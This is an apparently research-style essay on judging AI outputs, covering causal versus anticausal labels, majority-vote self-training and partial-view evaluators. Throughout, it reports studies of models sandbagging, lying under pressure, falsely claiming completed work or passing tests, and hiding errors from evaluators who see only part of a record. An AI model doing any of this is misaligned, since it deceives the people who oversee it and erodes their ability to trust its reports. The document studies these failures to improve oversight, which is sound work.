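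Position bias can be seen without an answer key, but a model could learn to hide it. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) warns that a sufficiently sophisticated model could imitate both the accuracy and the spread of honest answers. P(x|z) would then be the same for both intentions, and the two humps would merge, as they would for 1s and 7s with the same top strokes.

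### The same wrong answer, by mistake and on purpose

Suppose a policy twice names Sydney as the capital of Australia. The first time it is mistaken, but the second time it knows the answer is Canberra and says Sydney to look less capable. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes an earlier experiment similar to the second case, in which a model instructed to hold back gave wrong answers to questions it otherwise got right.

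Neither answer gets the label "correct", and only the second gets the label "sabotaged". Changing "Sydney" to "Canberra" would make either answer correct but wouldn't change whether the policy had meant to get it wrong. By the intervention test, predicting "correct" from the answer is causal because that label describes the text, while predicting "sabotaged" is anticausal because that label describes the policy that wrote it.

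The same difference appears in the formula for predicting a label Y when there is a hidden intention:

P(Y|x) = Σ_z P(Y|x, z) P(z|x)

- If Y is "correct", the text settles the matter and P(Y|x, z) is the same for every z. The probabilities P(z|x) add up to 1, so the intention drops out.
- If Y is "sabotaged", P(Y|x, z) is 1 when z is sabotage and 0 otherwise. What remains is P(z|x), which follows from the mixture by Bayes' rule.

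Suppose the policy sabotages 10% of its answers, always by saying Sydney, and says Sydney by mistake in a fifth of the other 90%. Sydney then makes up 28% of all answers. All of these are wrong, but only about 36% of them (10 in 28) are sabotage. We could estimate the 28% from unlabelled answers, but not how it divides into sabotage and error, because each output is a single word.

Researchers who study honesty label it separately from accuracy. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief in order to make someone else believe it, and inaccuracy as holding a false belief. The researchers pressure a model to make a false statement and separately ask it about the same fact in a neutral way. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87)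 but to be less honest (−0.60). A judge who treated accuracy as a sign of honesty would therefore have ranked many of these models wrongly.

Labels about the author also differ in whether they describe beliefs or intentions. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tries to detect statements that a model believes to be false, whether or not the model intends to deceive anyone. Both beliefs and intentions are hard to judge from the text alone. In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025), a Mistral language model had to say whether texts were deceptive. Its explanations relied mostly on the factual accuracy of the text and rarely dealt with the author's intent to deceive.

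### Did the rating or the review come first?

Reviews offer a parallel. A diner may decide on two stars and then write a review to justify them, or may write down what was good and bad and then work out a rating. Predicting the rating from the text is anticausal in the first case and causal in the second. In *Do LLMs Think Fast and Slow?*, Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2024) tried to infer from finished reviews whether the rating or the text had come first.

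Their test uses the peak-end rule from psychology. When people judge a past experience by feel, they give extra weight to its most intense moment and its end. Lyu and colleagues assume that a reviewer who starts with the rating follows this rule, while one who starts with the text weighs everything equally. A program scores the sentiment of each sentence from 1 to 5, and two numbers measure how well each account fits the actual rating y:

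- λ₁ is the distance between y and the average of all the sentences.
- λ₂ is the distance between y and the average of two sentences, the last one and the peak, which is the one furthest from the neutral score of 3.

The test classifies the text as coming first if λ₁ is smaller and the rating as coming first if λ₂ is smaller. For example, the sentences in a four-star review of a bar score 4.57, 4.67, 4.53, 4.20 and 1.60. The overall average is 3.91, so λ₁ is about 0.09. The highest and last scores average 3.14, so λ₂ is about 0.87, and the test classifies the review as text first.

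By this test, the text came first in 56% of Yelp reviews, 54% of Amazon reviews and 39% of app reviews. The nearly even split is weak evidence, because every review has to be classified one way or the other, and a test that measured nothing might also divide them roughly in half. Nobody observed the order in which the reviewers worked, and the test covers only reviews of at least five sentences. It also considers only the text and the rating, although a bad meal could cause both.

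Lyu and colleagues offer some indirect support. They asked language models to predict the ratings of Yelp reviews, using prompts that described either the rating or the text as coming first. On the reviews classed as rating-first, a prompt describing that order raised GPT-4's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, from 62.6 with a standard prompt to 76.8. But a prompt describing the wrong order also raised it, to 72.5, so most of the gain didn't depend on the order being right. On the text-first reviews, the wrong order worked better than the right one (58.6 against 54.2).

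The comparison is still useful for AI outputs because it shows how a dataset could mix both directions under a single label. An earlier paper by the same group, *Psychologically-Inspired Causal Prompts* (Lyu, Jin and colleagues, 2023), adds a third case, in which an outside annotator reads the review and guesses the author's rating. The paper classes this case as causal, as Jin and colleagues did for annotated intent. A judge's verdict that an AI output was sabotaged is likewise an effect of the output, although the intention to sabotage came before the output.

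### Predicting quality from intention

Someone who holds the causal view can accept all the evidence for personas and hidden aims, and reply that intention may predict quality without being what the quality label means. For example, if a saboteur writes a valid proof by accident, the proof is still valid.

Some of the persona experiments suggest that knowing which persona wrote an answer may help someone predict whether it is safe, but not help much in predicting whether it is true. When Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues amplified the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o, the model recommended more illegal acts but made no more factual errors. Amplifying another feature, which responds to sarcasm and satire, did increase factual errors.

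For a learner who can't check the answers, though, a good predictor is valuable whatever the label means. In the example with 100 questions, suppose the policy gets 80% right when it tries and 25% right when it picks options without regard to the question. A learner who can't tell the two kinds of output apart expects 74.5% of answers to be right, while a learner who can tell them apart expects 80% or 25%, depending on the output, and knows which outputs to distrust. The learner needs some reliable labels to estimate those percentages, and has to assume that other outputs in the same group are of similar quality. Even then, the learner can't tell which 20 answers are wrong in an output where the policy tried.

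The reward-model study by Lu and colleagues shows the value and limits of such a predictor. In their causal graph, the human intention in the prompt causes both the response and the reward. This makes it a potential confounder, but not a hidden difference between answers to the same prompt, since they all share it. Their prompt decoder learned from 20,000 prompts with four responses each and no preference labels. Adding its signal raised the accuracy of their larger reward model on RewardBench from 83.22% to 86.83%. Responses without preference labels thus improved the reward model, apparently by helping it recognise answers that address the request.

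But addressing the request isn't always good. On safety questions, the same model's accuracy fell from 89.73% to 88.24%. Lu and colleagues explain that the right response to a harmful request may be to refuse, which the decoder can mistake for being off topic. They also warn that their signal may reward answers that are relevant but false. An intention inside the policy would be a similarly weak guide to truth, since a policy that is trying to help can still be mistaken. The policy's knowledge may matter more than its intention on factual questions.

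## The case that outputs come from knowledge of the right answer

A person who knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia will say so every time, while someone who is guessing might say Sydney today and Melbourne tomorrow. If a policy behaves the same way, its correct answers to a question will agree and its wrong answers will vary. Repeated answers to one question would then help show which answer is correct, even if nobody had labelled any of them.

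On this view, the right answer comes before the output and shapes it through the policy's knowledge, much as someone's intention to write a 7 shapes the image. A judge could then work backwards from many outputs to the right answer.

### When the commonest answer is right

Suppose a question has seven possible answers. A policy recalls the right one in 30% of its outputs and guesses evenly among all seven in the rest. Each answer gets 10% of outputs from guessing, so the right answer makes up 40% of outputs and each of the six wrong ones makes up 10%. The right answer is therefore the most common one, even though 60% of outputs are wrong.

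Suppose another policy has learned a misconception about a question with five possible answers. It recalls the misconception in 50% of its outputs and the right answer in 25%, and it guesses evenly among all five answers in the remaining 25%. The misconception then makes up 55% of outputs, the right answer 30%, and the other three answers 5% each.

| | Right answer 40%, six wrong answers 10% each | Misconception 55%, right answer 30%, three others 5% each |
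|---|---|---|
| Chance that one output is right | 40% | 30% |
| Chance that two outputs are right, if they agree | 73% | 22.5% |
| Chance that the commonest of 64 outputs is right | over 99% | about 1% |

Agreement is good evidence that an answer is correct under the first policy, but evidence that it is wrong under the second. You can't detect the misconception from the level of agreement either, since the second policy's 55% looks more convincing than the first's 40%.

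Sampling more outputs doesn't solve this problem. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that a vote can go wrong because a small sample misses the policy's most likely answer, or because that answer is itself wrong. For questions with two possible answers, they show that the risk of missing the most likely answer is at most exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²), where m is the number of outputs and ρ is the proportion that are correct. If 60% are correct, this limit is 28% for 64 outputs and less than 0.01% for 500. But if the most likely answer is wrong, a larger sample makes the vote more likely to pick it. They conclude that identifying this error generally requires outside supervision.

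A majority vote also discards information, because it treats an answer with 40% support the same whether its closest rival has 10% or 39%. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises majority voting for this reason, and also warns that a majority may reflect a systematic error. Using the whole distribution could show how close the vote was, but it wouldn't remove the systematic error. The proportions 55, 30, 5, 5 and 5 would look the same whether the most common answer came from a true memory or a false one.

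### Agreement as the only reward

If the answer a model gives most often is usually right, it should be possible to train the model on agreement among its answers alone. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tried this on test questions without using the answer key. The model produces 64 answers to each question, and the most common one becomes the label. An answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. Reinforcement learning makes the rewarded answers more likely, and the process then repeats with the updated model.

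This raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, from 12.9% to 40.2% on the AIME 2024 competition problems and from 46.7% to 83.4% on the MATH-500 benchmark. On MATH-500, the model improved almost as much as one trained on the true answers. The method helped much less on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, where changes across six models ranged from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 4.9. One possible reason is that wrong answers can't vary much when there are only a few options.

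Some of the gain in experiments like this may have nothing to do with finding the right answer. In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) had a model write its own problems and rewarded its solutions for agreeing with the majority. Accuracy on three-digit multiplication rose from 79.1% to 94.8%, while a baseline that rewarded only the format of the answers reached 82.6%. On linear equations, the majority reward raised accuracy from 44% to 60%, and the format reward alone raised it to 55.3%. The format reward therefore produced a gain about 70% as large on linear equations without using any information about which answers were right.

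Zuo and colleagues also asked why training worked on AIME problems when the vote was usually wrong. Early in training, the most common answer was correct for only 37% of the problems, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. They call this a "lucky hit". For example, suppose the right answer makes up 5% of outputs, the most common wrong answer makes up 16%, and the rest are scattered. The wrong answer wins the vote, so training wrongly rewards 16% of outputs and wrongly withholds the reward from 5%. The other 79% are wrong and correctly get no reward.

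A judge that rejected everything would have been right about 87% of the time, because only about 13% of the model's answers were correct to begin with, so the 92% is only about five points above that baseline. Lucky hits also depend on the model's errors being scattered. For the policy with the misconception, the vote would wrongly reward 55% of outputs and wrongly reject 30%, so 85% of the rewards would be wrong.

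Longer training shows a more basic weakness. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used much the same reward on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and at first matched the accuracy of training on true answers. On DAPO, a set of about 17,000 harder problems, accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. The model had started giving nearly the same final answer to every problem, which earns the highest possible reward because its answers to each problem then agree. Agreement was evidence of knowledge before training, but training on agreement gave the answers another reason to agree.

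Shafayat and colleagues found several ways to prevent or delay the collapse. One was to stop training early, using true answers for 1% of the problems to find the peak. Another was to take all the votes from the original model, so that the model in training couldn't influence its own labels. A third was to train only on the easiest third of the problems. With the last two methods, what agreement measures changes less during training, but neither method can detect when the original model's most common answer is wrong.

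He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what such a reward does to a single question. Let p be the probability of the commonest answer, and let β be the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current policy. If training fully optimised the reward before the next vote, the new probability would be

p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

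Each round therefore multiplies the odds of the most common answer by e^(1/β). If this factor is 2, the misconception in the earlier example grows from 55% to 71% and then 83%, while the right answer shrinks from 30% to 19% and then 11%. For the policy whose most common answer was right, that answer grows from 40% to 57% and then 73%. Real training makes only part of this change in each round, but He and colleagues prove that it still ends up at the original majority answer as long as the majority doesn't change along the way.

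They found a similar pattern when they rewarded confidence instead of agreement. They trained a small model on each of 25 mathematics problems separately, rewarding answers to which the model gave a high probability. On 22 problems, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, whether right or wrong. On the other three, its answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong.

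This seems to conflict with Zuo and colleagues' finding that a trained model's average answer could be more accurate than the original model's majority vote. But the theorem covers one question at a time, and a model uses the same weights for all questions, so training on one can change its answers to others. He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems for which nearly all the initial majority votes were wrong, and its accuracy on two other benchmarks still improved. A better test score after this kind of training therefore doesn't show that the votes were correct.

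Later methods can keep the right answer from disappearing without being able to identify it. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) proves for a simplified model of training that encouraging variety doesn't change the ranking of answers if it treats them all alike, so an answer that starts in second place stays there. In the paper's experiments, a bonus for rare answers made it more likely that at least one of 32 attempts was right, but lowered the accuracy of a single attempt.

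Correcting a mistake that many of a model's attempts share takes information from outside those attempts. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how a common wrong answer can gain votes from round to round, and uses checks by an external tool to correct it. Chen and colleagues used unit tests for programming problems, since running a program can reveal a shared mistake. They explain that two copies of a model are equally prone to error, so agreement between them isn't reliable verification.

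### Correctness in a model's internal states

If knowledge shapes the output, signs of that knowledge may exist inside the model before the output does. Researchers look for them with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. They usually report a probe's AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen correct case above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

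Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, recorded a model's activity after it had read a question but before it began to answer. They averaged the activity separately for questions the model went on to answer correctly and for those it got wrong, and used the difference between the two averages as the probe. A probe trained on trivia questions also worked for questions about cities, people's birth years and Olympic medals, but it failed on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems. About 160 labelled questions were enough to train a robust probe.

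The signal also appears outside trivia. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) used a probe on a small model's hidden states to predict whether its code would pass the tests on 444 programming tasks. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.881 before the model had written any code. Some of this could come from prompt length, since harder tasks may have longer descriptions, and length alone gave 0.657. But the probe still reached 0.842 after Di Cicco removed the linear effect of length from the hidden states.

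Probes don't transfer equally well to other data. Jafar, Ghani and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?*, tested probes that predict errors before the small model Gemma-3-4B-IT answers. When they trained a probe on one set of medical questions and tested it on another, the average AUROC fell from 0.624 to 0.558. For reading comprehension, it fell from 0.759 to 0.709. Training on several datasets and using only 250 of the 2,560 measurements raised the AUROC on an unseen dataset to as much as 0.689 for medical questions and 0.807 for reading comprehension. Transfer between medical questions and reading comprehension was no better than chance.

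*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) reports better transfer between GSM8K and OlympiadBench, a harder collection of competition problems. A probe trained on either set beat all the baselines on the other. Both sets contain mathematics, so this result is compatible with probes failing to transfer between different kinds of task. There may be several signals of likely success, each tied to a type of question, rather than one signal for truth.

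A probe that predicts quality before the answer begins can't be using features of the answer, so it is good evidence that something upstream of the output predicts quality. That may be little more than how hard the question is for the model. The internal state at that point is also the same for every answer the model might give to that prompt. If the model answers a question correctly 40% of the time, the probe can at best recover that rate, and can't identify which answers are correct.

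A reading taken after the model starts responding can differ between answers to the same question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) applied a probe to a model's activity over the prompt and the first 48 tokens (words or parts of words) of its reasoning. Among responses that hadn't yet stated an answer, the probe predicted eventual correctness with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for surface features of the text. The probe kept some predictive power when the study compared two answers to the same question. Across different questions, though, a language model fine-tuned to read the visible text did about as well as the probe, which means that much of the activity's information about correctness was also available in the text.

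### Turning a generator into a judge

A policy's own output probabilities can also be used to judge responses. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) formalize this for base models, which are trained only to imitate text. They divide the plausible responses into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and define a classification task, "Is-It-Valid". Half the test items are valid responses drawn from the training distribution, and half are errors drawn uniformly from E. The classifier accepts a response if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors in E.

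For the policy that gives the right answer 40% of the time, the threshold is 1/6, or about 17%. The right answer passes and all six wrong ones fail, so a policy that is wrong in 60% of its outputs yields a perfect judge. Setting the threshold requires no labels, and anyone who can't see the policy's probabilities can estimate them by counting outputs.

Kalai and colleagues prove a general relation between the two error rates:

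err ≥ 2 × err_IIV − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the proportion of the model's outputs that are errors.
- err_IIV is the proportion of Is-It-Valid items that the classifier gets wrong.
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid responses divided by the number of errors.
- δ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the accepted responses and the total that the training distribution gives them.

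They use the result to explain hallucinations. A model that can't tell valid statements from errors must also generate errors. For judging, the inequality is more useful rearranged as err_IIV ≤ ½(err + |V|/|E| + δ). Suppose a model states people's birthdays. For each person, there are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". If 10% of the model's outputs are errors and δ is zero, the classifier's error rate is at most about 5.3%.

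Kalai and colleagues argue that δ should be small after a model's initial training. If δ were large, multiplying the probabilities of all the accepted responses by some factor would improve the model's fit to its training text, and training tends to make such easy improvements. Later reinforcement learning optimizes a different objective and can increase δ.

The guarantee covers errors drawn evenly from all possible errors, but the errors in AI outputs are mostly the ones that policies make often. For the policy with the misconception, there are four possible wrong answers, so the threshold is 25%. The policy gives the misconception a probability of 55% and the right answer 30%, so the classifier accepts both. On the Is-It-Valid task, the classifier is wrong only 12.5% of the time, because the misconception is one of four equally likely errors. On the policy's own outputs, it accepts 85%,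 and only about 35% of those are right.

The theorem also assumes that the training text contains no errors. This is a reasonable simplification for Kalai and colleagues, who want to show that even perfect data would lead to mistakes, and they acknowledge that models repeat errors from real text. But much of the case for using the model as a judge depends on this assumption, because it guarantees that the text the model learned to imitate was valid. If the text often repeated a misconception, a model that imitated it perfectly would give the misconception a high probability.

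Another difficulty is that the threshold applies to whole responses, and a policy may word the right answer in hundreds of ways, each with a low probability. Voting avoids this in mathematics by comparing only the final answers, but there is no equally simple way to decide whether two essays agree.

### Is the right answer a common cause?

The right answer to a question seems to influence both the output and the label. The policy may know the right answer when it produces the output, and the label depends on whether the output matches that answer. This looks like confounding, and under the 2012 rule, unlabelled data can help when input and label are confounded.

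But the input to a judge includes the question. Suppose a policy answers two questions, 7 + 5 and 7 + 6. If we look only at its answers, the right answer varies between 12 and 13, and the outputs vary with it. Once we know that the question is 7 + 5, the right answer is always 12. Something that never varies can't explain why one output is correct and another isn't. If q is the question, x the output and a(q) the right answer, then

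P(correct | q, x) = 1 if x = a(q), and 0 otherwise

Quality is again a function of the input, as the causal view holds.

The policy recalls the answer for some outputs and not others, and knowing which would help someone predict whether an output they hadn't seen was correct. But a guessed 12 is just as correct as a recalled 12, so recall, like the intention behind a proof, affects quality only through the output and doesn't confound the relationship between output and quality.

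This reply assumes that the judge uses the question. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* tested this by hiding the question from reward models. Using a small reward model to choose among 16 solutions raised a mathematics model's average accuracy on four benchmarks from 64.4% to 66.5%. With the question hidden, accuracy still reached 66.1%. If a judge ignores the question, the right answer isn't held fixed, so it can again act as a hidden common cause of the output and the label.

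Even when the question is known, the right answer can be a common cause of a policy's output distribution for that prompt and the standard of quality, although it doesn't confound individual outputs with their labels. If Australia had chosen a different capital, the books that policies learn from would be different, and so would the answer keys. The choice of Canberra therefore influenced both how often a policy says "Canberra" and the rule that marks "Canberra" correct. In arithmetic, nobody can change the right answer to see what happens, so it is less clear that it counts as a cause.

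A learner who thinks the policy has probably learned the right answer shouldn't have independent prior beliefs about the output distribution and the standard, whether or not the right answer counts as a cause. By the earlier Bayesian argument, unlabelled outputs can then provide information about the standard. The causal arrow still runs from output to quality, but the assumption of independent mechanisms fails.

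In the example of the clerk who stamped images with long strokes, suppose the writers knew the clerk's limit and usually kept their strokes above it. The strokes would still determine the stamps, but someone who knew the writers' habit could learn about the limit from unlabelled images. A policy that knows many right answers is like these writers because it favours outputs that meet the standard, plausibly because training has pushed it towards them.

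How much this helps depends on how often the policy's most common answer is right. A learner can't work that out from unlabelled outputs alone, but it can estimate it from a sample of labelled questions. If the most common answer is right for 80 of 100 questions with reliable labels, the learner can estimate about an 80% chance that it is right on similar questions. The 80% is only an average, however, and will mislead the learner on questions where many outputs share the same misconception.

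## What the judge is shown

On the causal view, an output's quality depends only on the prompt and the output. Whether this holds depends on which quality the judge must predict and how much the judge sees. A coding agent may edit files and run commands for an hour, then report in one sentence that all tests passed. The output is the whole record of what the agent did, but a judge often sees only that sentence.

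An input is complete for a label if it contains everything the label depends on, and partial if it leaves something out.

### Correct, helpful, safe

The question and the proof are a complete input for judging whether the proof is correct. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) distinguishes an evaluator who can't see everything an AI system did from one who sees it all but can't assess it. Its example of the second is someone reading an attempted proof of a conjecture. That reader's verdicts are noisy, even though the input is complete. A reader who can't follow the argument may rely on signs such as a tidy layout, and how often a tidy proof is correct depends on who writes it. A judge of limited ability can therefore behave like one with a partial input.

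Helpfulness also depends on the user's situation. Suppose people ask how to clear a printer error without naming the printer. Half own model M, where a reset clears the error, and half own model N, where it doesn't. A policy that sees only the question helps half the people it advises to reset, no matter how often it gives that advice. A policy that remembers earlier conversations can recommend a reset only to owners of model M, and then the advice always helps. A judge who sees only the question and the answer reads the same text in both cases.

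Let v be what the judge sees and h what it doesn't. Then

P(Y|v) = Σ_h P(Y|v, h) P(h|v)

The first factor is the standard of quality for the complete input, which is the same for every policy. The second is how likely each hidden fact h is, given what the judge sees, v. If the policy has no information about h beyond what is in v, switching to a new policy doesn't change this factor, and the visible text still predicts helpfulness in the same way. If the policy has more information than the judge, the printer model influences both the answer and its helpfulness, so it confounds the relationship between them.

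Whether an agent's action is safe depends on its consequences. Deleting a folder is harmless if there is a backup and may be a disaster if there isn't. The command alone is not enough to work out what will happen, though the command and the state of the computer together may be. Some consequences also depend on later events, such as whether anybody needs the files, so nobody has a complete input when the agent acts. The same command is also safer from an agent that looks for a backup first than from one that doesn't.

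### The report that all tests passed

Suppose two policies write code, run the tests and report the result. Policy A passes the tests in 90% of runs and misreports 10% of its failures as passes. Policy B passes the tests in 60% of runs and misreports 75% of its failures as passes. Both report every pass correctly.

| Per 1,000 runs | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Tests pass | 900 | 600 |
| Tests fail, but the agent reports a pass | 10 | 300 |
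| Reports that all tests passed | 910 | 900 |
| Share of these reports that are true | 98.9% | 66.7% |

The text is the same, but P(Y|X) has changed. If the input were complete and caused the label, P(Y|X) would be the standard of quality, and a new policy could change only P(X). Predicting the test result from the report is anticausal by the intervention test, because rewriting the report wouldn't change the result. The figures are the same whether the agent misreports deliberately or carelessly.

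Although the 2012 rule allows unlabelled data to help in anticausal prediction, unlabelled reports would be nearly useless here. The two policies claim success in 91% and 90% of runs, so counting the claims wouldn't show which policy to trust. The test output would settle the matter if it came from the final version of the code. *AgentSWE* (2026), which had coding agents build other agents, describes a case where it didn't. GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required results, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run.

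*AgentSWE* also found that all nine reports contradicted by the records were claims of completion. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure. A new policy may therefore affect the reliability of admissions of failure less than that of claims of success.

### Changing the policy while the visible output stays the same

The example suggests that we can test whether a judge's input leaves out something that matters by collecting identical visible outputs from two policies, reliably determining which are good, and comparing the results with the judge's stated probabilities. A judge is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the outputs it gives an 80% chance of being good are in fact good. A judge that learned from policy A to give outputs reporting "all tests passed" a 98.9% chance of being good is perfectly calibrated on those outputs under policy A, but is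 overconfident by 32 percentage points after a switch to policy B.

The visible outputs have to be identical. Otherwise, a judge's overall calibration could change just because the new policy writes more of the outputs that the judge always got wrong.

Failing the test shows that something outside the judge's input affects quality and differs between the policies. But policies can pass even when the judge's input leaves out something that affects quality. For example, two policies given only the printer question would pass, even though the judge isn't given the printer model.

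*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) has data for a rough version of the comparison. The researchers gave twelve models long review tasks, such as a security audit, and checked the records to see whether each model had read at least one line from every file. Claude Fable 5 did so in 47 of 100 runs and falsely claimed a complete review in 39. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 25 of 100 and made the false claim in 48. Gemini 3.1 Pro never covered every file in 40 runs, but claimed to in 22. If the models claimed a complete review every time they covered all the files, then 55% of Fable's claims were true, 34% of Sonnet's and none of Gemini's. The comparison is rough because the models worded their claims differently and Gemini attempted only two of the five tasks.

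Runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, while runs that covered every file missed 32%.

An agent's claim of success can also be more reliable in some settings than in others. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' closing messages with the final state of a database in simulated customer service. Depending on the model, agents presented between 13% and 79% of their failures as successes. The average was 45% for airline tasks but 3% for telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result. If every successful run also ended in a claim of success, those claims were true about 89% of the time for airline tasks and 99.6% for telecom tasks.

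Long outputs rarely match word for word, so Mohammadi (2026) constructed matching ones in *trajectory-judge*. A scripted agent at a simulated support desk handled refunds correctly, and a program then inserted one fault into a copy of each run. Some faults, such as issuing a refund without checking eligibility, left the final reply identical. A language model that saw only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the matching correct runs exactly as often. No judge shown only the request and the reply could do better, because they are identical in the correct and faulty runs.

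When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 correct runs. Part of the improvement came from the instructions. When the model saw every step but was told to judge only the reply, the gap between its flag rates on faulty runs and the matching correct runs fell from 100 to 69 percentage points. A smaller model that saw the full record and was told to check each step flagged every correct run. These runs were short and scripted, with artificial faults, so real records are probably harder to judge.

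Advani's results support that suspicion. Five judge models were given full records of customer-service runs, in some cases with the exact requirements of the task, and none exceeded an AUROC of 0.65 at telling false successes from real ones. They gave higher scores to runs that contained confident phrases such as "successfully", whatever had happened in the database. A simple classifier trained on word counts and true outcomes reached 0.83 on new tasks, so the records contained useful evidence that the judges misread.

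A judge with a partial view can also miss successes. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes judges that failed phone-operating agents on tasks they had completed, because no screenshot showed the result, such as a changed setting. Other judges relied on the last screenshot and missed evidence from earlier steps.

With real coding sessions, checking a report against the record works fairly well. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of 435 reports. In one session, an agent reported that it had fixed a database's missing tables, but the user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent's routine had discarded every command because each began with a comment. The paper's detector compares each claim with the record of the work before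 the report. Its macro-F1 score, which gives faithful and unfaithful reports equal weight, was 93%. The same model scored about 13 points lower when given the same records but only a general request to find unfaithful claims. The human annotators used these records too, so the score doesn't cover claims that the records can't settle.

### Human feedback from partial observations

Lang, Foote and colleagues worked out what happens when developers train a policy on the verdicts of people who see only part of what it did. In *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), an evaluator sees an observation o, such as a log file, and forms a belief B(s|o) about the sequence of events s behind it. If G(s) is the true value of those events, the evaluator values the observation at

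Σ_s B(s|o) G(s)

This is the earlier sum over hidden facts, except that the evaluator's beliefs replace the true probabilities. The two sums agree only if the evaluator has the right beliefs about the policy. Lang and colleagues show that an ideal reasoner who knew the exact policy would judge its average value correctly without looking at any output, but they call this case unrealistic. Someone who knew the policy was B could correctly say that two thirds of its success reports are true, but still wouldn't know which ones.

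In the paper's main example, an agent installs software and can suppress error messages. It loses 5 points for a visible failure and 5 + r for a hidden one, where r is the penalty for hiding it. If the log shows no result, the evaluator assigns probability p to a hidden failure and 1 − p to the agent never having tried, which loses no points. The evaluator therefore expects a loss of p(5 + r) points, which is less than the loss for a visible failure whenever p < 5/(5 + r). With r = 1, training on the evaluator's verdicts favours hiding errors unless the evaluator is at least 83% sure that a log with no result means a hidden failure.

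A developer who knew the evaluator's beliefs could sometimes correct for them, but not always. Suppose an installation succeeds, and the log looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. If the evaluator thinks both are equally likely, the verdict depends only on the average of their two values. Values of 10 and 10 would produce the same feedback as values of 30 and −10, yet if suppressing errors has the value 30, a policy should always do it. Lang and colleagues prove that feedback identifies the true values, up to an added constant, only if every such change in the values would alter the evaluator's average for at least one possible observation. More verdicts can't remove this ambiguity, just as they couldn't reveal a judge's error rates in the earlier example.

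In four small simulations, ordinary training never produced the best policy, while training that accounted for the evaluator's partial view produced it in three. The researchers attribute one of the three to luck, since their theory predicted that ambiguity would remain. They also gave the learner the evaluator's exact beliefs, which nobody knows for real people.

### Causes and effects in the same input

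A fuller record usually contains both causes and effects of quality. A program's code determines whether the program works, and test logs and user complaints are consequences of whether it does. Let C be the prompt and the code, Y whether the program works, and E the later evidence. Von Kügelgen and colleagues, whose medical example combined risk factors with symptoms, write the joint distribution as

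P(C, Y, E) = P(C) P(Y|C) P(E|C, Y)

If these three factors are independent mechanisms, P(C) carries no information about the other two. But unlabelled pairs of code and evidence also reveal

P(E|C) = Σ_y P(Y = y|C) P(E|C, Y = y)

This distribution mixes the two factors the judge needs for P(Y|C, E), so it can be informative about quality. Code without evidence can't help the judge in this way.

Suppose a test suite passes 95% of working programs and 10% of faulty ones. Among many unlabelled programs, the pass rate is 78% for those that validate their input and 27% for those that don't. If a share w of a group works, its pass rate is 0.95w + 0.10(1 − w), so w is 80% for the first group and 20% for the second. A program that passes therefore has a 97% chance of working if it validates its input, and a 70% chance if it doesn't.

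Those programs didn't need labels, but estimating the 95% and 10% figures requires reliable ones. The calculation also assumes that the suite makes errors at the same rates in both groups. The log is effectively another noisy label. Von Kügelgen and colleagues use a similar thought experiment, in which the effect is a noisy copy of the label, to show that unlabelled causes and effects together can be more useful than unlabelled effects alone.

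A judge that could work out exactly what a program does would not need the log, because the code determines the result. The log helps other judges because it records some of what they would otherwise have to work out.

User reactions are weaker evidence. Yang and colleagues found dissatisfaction in 40% of user messages about unfaithful reports, compared with 18% of random messages from other sessions. But they had selected cases in which the user challenged the agent, which inflates the difference. Excluding the messages that made the first challenge lowered the 40% figure to 31%. Users who believe a false report may also not complain.

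An agent's own report and a test log are both effects of how the work went, but the policy writes the report and the test software writes the log. A new policy can therefore change what "all tests passed" means in a report, but the same line in a log keeps its meaning unless the policy has learned to produce faulty code that passes the tests.

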